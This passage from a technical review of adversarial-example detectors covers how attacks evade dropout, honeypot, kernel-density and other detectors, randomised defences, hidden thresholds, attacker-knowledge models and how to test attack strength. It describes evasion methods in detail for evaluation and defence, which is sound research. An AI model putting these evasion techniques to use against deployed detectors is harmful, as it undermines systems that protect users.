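Carlini and Wagner used L = 30 and a strict threshold of τ = 0.02. If 29 runs give one label and one run gives another, all with complete confidence, U is 2 × (1/30) × (29/30), or about 0.064, and the detector rejects the image. The detector caught 96 per cent of examples from two simple attacks on MNIST, with a false positive rate below 1 per cent. When the attacker ignored the detector, it also caught 75 per cent of examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack on MNIST and 95 per cent on CIFAR-10.

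Their first adaptive attack used the combined function G that had beaten the detector networks, with U(x) in place of the detector's logit. The detector still caught 60 per cent of the resulting adversarial examples. They concluded that the attack failed because U depends on probabilities instead of logits, which left the search without a workable constant c.

The second attack leaves out U altogether. It samples K dropout patterns and holds each one fixed, which gives K ordinary networks with logits Z₁ to Z_K. It then minimises the usual distortion term plus c times the combined loss

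ℓ′(x′) = Σ ℓⱼ(x′), summed over the K networks

where ℓⱼ is the standard classifier loss computed with Zⱼ. If every sampled network gives the target label, a newly drawn one probably will too, and the variance stays low. This attack fooled the classifier and passed the detector 98 per cent of the time. It doesn't use τ, so hiding the value 0.02 would not have got in its way.

The attack needed considerably more distortion. On MNIST, the mean L2 distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.68, close to the level at which people begin to notice the changes. Carlini and Wagner call this the largest increase among the defences they tested, although they report 3.81 for kernel density. On CIFAR-10, the mean rose to 1.1, about five times the baseline, but the changes were still invisible.

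The strict threshold helps explain the increase. To pass 95 per cent of the time, an image can produce a confident disagreement under only about one dropout pattern in 600. The attacker therefore has to find a change that works on almost all the networks that dropout can produce, which is much like making an adversarial example that transfers to an unknown model.

In Carlini and Wagner's usual transfer test on MNIST, their attack on the dropout detector succeeded 90 per cent of the time, or 98 per cent with 15 per cent more distortion (4.23). Hiding the model added little protection because the randomness had already forced the attacker to prepare for an unknown network. Of the ten detectors they studied, Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one they had not completely broken, and they saw randomisation as the most promising direction for research.

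### Repeating the query

If a detector accepts an input with probability p, an attacker who submits it n times can estimate p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). If p rises linearly from 0 to 1 across a band, finding the band's midpoint to within 1 per cent of its width requires a standard error of 0.01, or 2,500 queries at p = 0.5. With a fixed threshold, a binary search would reach the same precision in seven queries. Halving the error takes four times as many queries with the random detector, but only one extra query with the fixed one.

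An attacker who needs only one acceptance can keep submitting the same image and doesn't need to find the boundary. A detector without randomness would keep rejecting an image it rejected once, but with a randomised detector, an image that passes 10 per cent of the time has a 90 per cent chance of passing at least once in 22 tries. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until their parents give in. A service could refuse exact repeats, but would then have to deal with near copies, as stateful detectors do.

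### More margin for the attacker, more errors for users

An attacker with only one try can move further inside the accepted region. Suppose the scores of natural inputs follow a standard normal distribution and the detector adds normal noise to each score before comparing it with the threshold τ. The defender adjusts τ to keep the false positive rate at 5 per cent.

| Standard deviation of the noise | τ | Highest score that passes at least 99% of the time | Detection of an attack that scores 3 |
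|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.84 | 0.68 | 99% |
| 1 | 2.33 | 0 | 75% |

The noise forces a careful attacker to lower the score from 1.64 to 0, which usually requires more distortion. The benefit is limited because 0 is the median score for natural images, and attacks aiming for that median evaded the kernel density detector without any knowledge of τ. The noise also lets through a quarter of the attacks that score 3, all of which the fixed threshold stopped.

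Randomisation also makes the detector less reliable for honest users. An image with a score of 1 always passes a fixed threshold, but with the largest amount of noise in the table, the detector rejects it about 9 per cent of the time. Someone who submits the same photograph twice may therefore get two different answers. If the defender added the noise without raising τ, the false positive rate would rise from 5 to 12 per cent. Dropout also makes every query slower or more expensive, because the network has to run 30 times.

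A defender may be able to keep most of the benefit of randomness while giving the same answer each time an input is submitted. Lucas and colleagues took three randomised defences for classifiers and fixed their random numbers in advance. One of them, randomised smoothing, labels noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. With about five or more copies, the fixed version withstood a gradient attack as well as the random one, and repeated submissions didn't weaken it. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) supports this with a theorem that a majority vote over enough random draws, all made in advance, performs nearly as well as the original random classifier.

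The result was less clear for DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove both the noise and the attack. Its accuracy under attack was 88 per cent with fresh noise, 83 per cent when it alternated between two fixed noise patterns and 67 per cent with only one. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from the denoising. The 21-point gap between fresh noise and a single pattern could be a real benefit of changing the noise, or the changes may only have made the attack's gradients unreliable. They did not test the dropout detector, but a defender could fix its 30 dropout patterns in the same way. The attacker would still need an image that works on nearly all of them, and could no longer get a different result by submitting the same image again.

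## What an evaluation should assume the attacker knows

A detector's true positive rate applies only to the kind of attacker its designers tested, so they have to decide how much that attacker knows. Under Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which the designers of neural fingerprinting relied on, only the key has to stay secret, and the defender can easily replace it. The principle combines two requirements for military ciphers that Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883: the system should cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands, and its users should be able to change the key whenever they like.

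Carlini and Wagner end their 2017 paper with similar advice, which is to test whether a defence remains secure against an attacker who knows how it works. Their limited-knowledge attacker is close to the one Kerckhoffs had in mind if the trained detector and its threshold τ count as the key.

### Whether τ can serve as a key

A detector's threshold has far fewer possible values than a good encryption key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸, all equally secure. Suppose natural scores follow a standard normal distribution and the defender will accept any false positive rate between 0.1 and 10 per cent. The threshold τ then lies between 1.28 and 3.09, which leaves about 180 values in steps of 0.01. An attacker who can submit inputs with chosen scores and see whether they pass could find the right value in eight queries.

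Unlike an encryption key, a guess at τ also doesn't have to be exact. An image with a score of 1.2 passes at all 180 of those thresholds, which is why attackers who aimed for the median score never needed to estimate τ.

Replacing τ also causes a problem that replacing an encryption key does not, because a new threshold changes how often the detector rejects honest users' inputs. If a service receives a million natural inputs a day, raising the false positive rate from 1 per cent to 5 per cent means 40,000 more wrong rejections daily. Moving τ to lower the false positive rate lets more attacks through.

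Some other secrets, such as a honeypot's trapdoor or a random subset of features, are more like keys because they have many possible values and the defender can choose a new one without changing the false positive rate much. But an attacker can estimate the honeypot's signature from the classifier, and attacks built against a detector that uses all the features often worked against one that uses a secret subset. A secret therefore protects a detector only if the attacker can't build a good enough substitute from what is public.

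### The case for a weaker attacker

Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't account for the point in *DAFAR* that real attackers seldom know everything. They may have to collect data, train a substitute model or pay for queries, and some will give up. In Mahmood and colleagues' tests, attacks on an undefended classifier succeeded much less often when the attacker had few training images. A test that assumes perfect knowledge can't measure how much protection comes from the attacker's limited knowledge.

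To test the argument, designers have to specify what the attacker lacks. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024) provides a framework for this, which divides an attacker's knowledge into information about the model, the data, the training and the defence. Within each category, it ranks one source of information above another if the attacker could work out the second from the first. For example, the model's weights rank above its scores, which rank above its labels, because an attacker can compute the scores from the weights and read the labels off the scores.

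The ranking is only partial because some attackers can't be ranked against each other, such as one who has the training data but can't send queries and one who can send queries but has no data. Papers often call both "black-box" attackers, although a defence may stop only one of them.

For the defence, the framework has three levels:

- An attacker with full awareness knows the algorithm and its parameters.
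- An attacker with partial awareness knows the algorithm and has a set of possible parameters, one of which is correct.
- An attacker with the least information has only a set of possible defences.

An attacker who knows everything except the detector's threshold, τ, has partial awareness and unusually few values to consider. These might be just the thresholds that give false positive rates of 0.1, 1, 5 and 10 per cent.

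Fenaux and Kerschbaum also surveyed 83 recent papers on attacking image classifiers. None of the attacks used information about a defence, so the survey can't show how much hiding a defence helps. It does show that hiding an undefended model achieves little. On ImageNet, an attack that used only output labels succeeded 99.5 per cent of the time, about as often as attacks that used the weights. Of the four attacks that relied on transfer, three succeeded between 72 and 93 per cent of the time, and the fourth succeeded 19 per cent of the time. These figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different papers, with different networks and distortion limits.

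An attack's success rate can overstate its effectiveness, because classifiers get some unaltered images wrong. In one group of ImageNet networks, the error rate on unaltered images averaged 25 per cent. An evaluation that counts every wrong answer as a success should also report the error rate on unaltered images, or attack only images that the system handled correctly before the attack.

### Three tests in order

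Carlini and Wagner recommend testing a detector against their three attackers in a fixed order:

1. Run a strong attack on the classifier alone, as a zero-knowledge attacker would. Any useful detector should catch it.
2. Design an attack on the classifier and detector together, with perfect knowledge of both.
3. Attack a copy of the detector and submit the results to the real one, as a limited-knowledge attacker would.

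The third test is worth running only after one particular combination of results:

| Zero-knowledge attack | Perfect-knowledge attack | What a limited-knowledge test adds |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Not needed | Nothing, because the attacker can use the same attack |
| Fails | Fails | Nothing, because knowing less can't help |
| Fails | Succeeds | A measure of how much the hidden information matters |

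Some detectors fail at the first step. One of the ten that Carlini and Wagner studied passes each image through a series of simple classifiers and rejects it if any of them flags it as adversarial. In its designers' tests, the first classifier caught 80 per cent of adversarial examples with no false positives. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack on MNIST, the same classifier caught 62 per cent, with a false positive rate of 37 per cent. The full series rejected 92 per cent of clean MNIST images and 98 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images, too many for practical use.

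A detector can also pass the first test by accident. Another of the ten uses principal component analysis, which describes each image as a sum of patterns, ordered by how much natural images vary along them. The last patterns were unusually strong in adversarial MNIST images. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border of the image, which is almost always black in MNIST but had been altered slightly by the attack. They found no detectable difference on CIFAR-10. An attacker who knew about the detector might evade it on MNIST by leaving the border alone.

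The reasoning behind the table assumes that each attacker makes the best use of what they know. In practice, well-informed evaluators can still run a bad attack, as happened with SafetyNet. If the first two attacks both fail, the detector may be strong, or the evaluators may not have found the right attack.

### Checking that the attack works

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reports that the share of defences evaluated with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by the time of the review in 2020. Even so, the reviewers needed only well-known techniques to break the thirteen defences they chose.

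A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Some designers also chose an objective that didn't match the attacker's goal, so even a perfect search could produce an image that failed to fool the defence. The reviewers' own attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, but none would have worked on every defence. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. A detector that survives a standard set of attacks, even one that includes the orthogonal attack, may therefore still be weak.

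Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a way to expose weak attacks. They plant an adversarial example and check whether the attack can find one. For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Make many noisy copies of the image. Some lie well inside the distortion limit and others exactly on it.
2. Keep the whole network except its last layer. Train a new last layer to put the inner copies in one class and the outer copies in another.
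3. Check that the new layer separates the two groups perfectly. Every outer copy is then an adversarial example for the original image.
4. Run the attack on the modified network and record whether it finds any adversarial example within the limit.
5. Try about as many random changes as the attack tried, to check that the task isn't too easy.

An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95 per cent of the images. If it does not pass, its failure against the real defence is poor evidence that the defence works.

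When the test is applied to a detector, the planted examples must also go undetected. Zimmermann and colleagues leave the detector unchanged and redraw the outer copies until it accepts them. But a detector designed for adversarial examples may accept almost any noisy copy, so an attack that ignores the detector could pass the test.

They therefore add an inverted test, in which the attacker has to find an image that the detector rejects. They plant outer copies that the detector rejects and count its rejections as acceptances. An attack has to pass both the original test and the inverted one.

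Zimmermann and colleagues checked thirteen published evaluations, and eleven failed, including all three evaluations of detectors. One of these detectors looks for unusual activity in the classifier's earlier layers. Its designers had reported that it stopped 99 per cent of attacks, but the attack they used ignored the detector. That attack scored 26 per cent on the regular test and 63 per cent on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote a new attack that also matched the features of a natural image. It scored 99 per cent on the test and cut the defence's accuracy under attack to below 12 per cent.

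Passing the test doesn't prove that an evaluation is sound. In one of the two flawed evaluations that passed, the attack worked, but its designers had set it to push inputs away from the classifier's predicted labels instead of the true ones, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. In the other, the test was too easy, since random changes succeeded more than 75 per cent of the time.

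An attack can also fail the test and still be useful. Bryniarski and colleagues' attack beat the real honeypot detector but failed the test. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that an even stronger attack may exist.

The test would need a small change for attackers who don't know τ. Many of them aim for the median score, but a planted example only has to score below the real threshold. Their attacks could therefore fail to reach the median on the modified network and still work well on the real detector. Evaluators could avoid this by planting examples that score at or below the median.

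### Evaluations published in 2026

Recent papers differ widely in what they assume the attacker knows. At one extreme, *USAD* gives the attacker full access to the classifier and the detector. The detector has no fixed threshold to hide, because its test calculates a new one for each set of images by repeatedly shuffling them with clean reference images. Anyone with the reference images can run the same calculation. Even so, the test caught 99.8 per cent of sets of twenty images under the adaptive attack, with a 5 per cent false positive rate.

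This assumes that the attacker knows a lot, but the attack itself may have been weak. It maximises the classifier's loss minus the detector's score, with no weight to balance the two. The choice of weight had made a large difference to attacks on the honeypot. The paper's general setting for attacks of this type is five steps, whereas Carlini's attacks on the honeypot took 100. Each of the five steps is a fifth of the distortion limit, so an attack that starts from the original image can move a pixel to the limit only if every step pushes it the same way.

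In *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker knows slightly less. The detector measures, inside a vision-language model, how far an input lies from a batch of clean examples. The attacker knows the model, the type of detector, the score and the rule for setting τ, but prepares the attack with a different batch of clean examples from the detector's.

Hiding the batch did not protect the simplest score, the mean distance to the ten nearest clean examples. In one test on the ALBEF model, its AUC fell from 99.75 per cent under an ordinary attack to 51.38 per cent under the adaptive one, which is close to guessing. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues nevertheless describe GeoDetect as robust, citing another score that estimates how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Under the adaptive attack, this score's AUC ranged from 84 to 95 per cent on one dataset,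 COCO, and from 32 to 92 per cent on the other, Flickr30k.

In several cases, the detector did better against the adaptive attack than against the ordinary one, which suggests that the adaptive attack was poor. The settings also changed between the two tests, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the attack. With ALBEF, for example, the reference batch shrank from 64 examples to 32.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report the detector's AUC and, for ordinary attacks, the false positive rate at which it catches 95 per cent of them. Neither figure measures how many attacks the detector would catch at a threshold chosen to reject few natural inputs. For example, if natural and adversarial scores are normally distributed with the same spread, a detector with an AUC of 90 per cent catches only about 30 per cent of attacks at a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

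The study *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* measures success at the threshold each detector would actually use. In its transfer attacks, the score that counts is

m(x) = logit(p(x)) − logit(τ), where logit(p) = log( p / (1 − p) )

Here p(x) is the probability that the target detector assigns to "fake", and τ is the target's own threshold. The attack succeeds if m(x) falls below zero for a fake image that the detector previously caught.

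The success rate depended heavily on how many attempts the attacker could make. Averaged over all pairs of detectors, a standard set of attacks succeeded 7.2 per cent of the time, and a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that allows for small rotations, shifts and noise succeeded 19.5 per cent of the time. The mean success rate rose to 64.5 per cent when an image counted as a success if any version of it got through. This count excluded versions made on detectors that shared the target's architecture or its complete set of fake training images.

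That figure is an upper bound, because the attacker would need to know which version of each image works. With two attacks and 30 or 40 eligible source detectors per target, an attacker who could see the target's decisions would have 60 or 80 versions of each image to try. The researchers conclude that hiding the model and training data does not make a detector robust.

Their thresholds were probably strict, however. They chose each one to maximise average accuracy on real and fake images. The detectors had a mean AUC of 75.3 per cent on a mixture of fakes. If scores for real and fake images were normal with equal spread, a detector with that AUC would wrongly flag about 31 per cent of real images at such a threshold. An altered image would pass more easily at a threshold that flagged only 1 per cent of real images.

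Some designers still don't run adaptive tests at all, as with Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's detector for medical scans.

### What to report

Readers can judge a claim about a hidden threshold only if the evaluators report the following:

- State exactly what is secret, such as τ, the detector's weights, its reference data, a key or fresh random numbers. Give the attacker everything else, and repeat the test with the secret revealed.
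- State what the attacker sees after each query: nothing, a decision, a score or logits.
- Give the query budget for each image, and include queries spent on preparation and on failed attacks.
- Report the true positive rate at a 1 per cent false positive rate, measured on clean images that played no part in setting τ. With 1,000 such images, the standard error of the false positive rate is about 0.3 percentage points. With 10,000, it is about 0.1.
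- Show how attack success and distortion change as τ varies.

The last item takes little extra work if the attack doesn't use τ. The evaluators can run it once, save each image's score and label, and count the successes at any threshold. If the attack stops just below an assumed threshold, they have to rerun it for each threshold they assume.

They can then test the effect of a wrong guess by letting the attacker assume one false positive rate while the defender uses another. The table gives a calculated example in which natural scores follow a standard normal distribution and the attacker's copy of the score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each entry is the share of attack images that the detector accepts.

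| Attacker aims for | Defender uses 1% | Defender uses 5% | Defender uses 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 1% false positives | 50% | 9% | 2% |
| Threshold at 5% false positives | 91% | 50% | 23% |
| Threshold at 10% false positives | 98% | 77% | 50% |
| Median natural score | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 99.5% |

In this example, an attacker who guesses badly can fail almost every time, so testing only one guess could make secrecy look very effective. The bottom row shows that a more cautious attacker hardly has to guess. If evaluators also report the mean distortion for each row, they can measure how much more distortion the cautious attack needs than one that knows τ.
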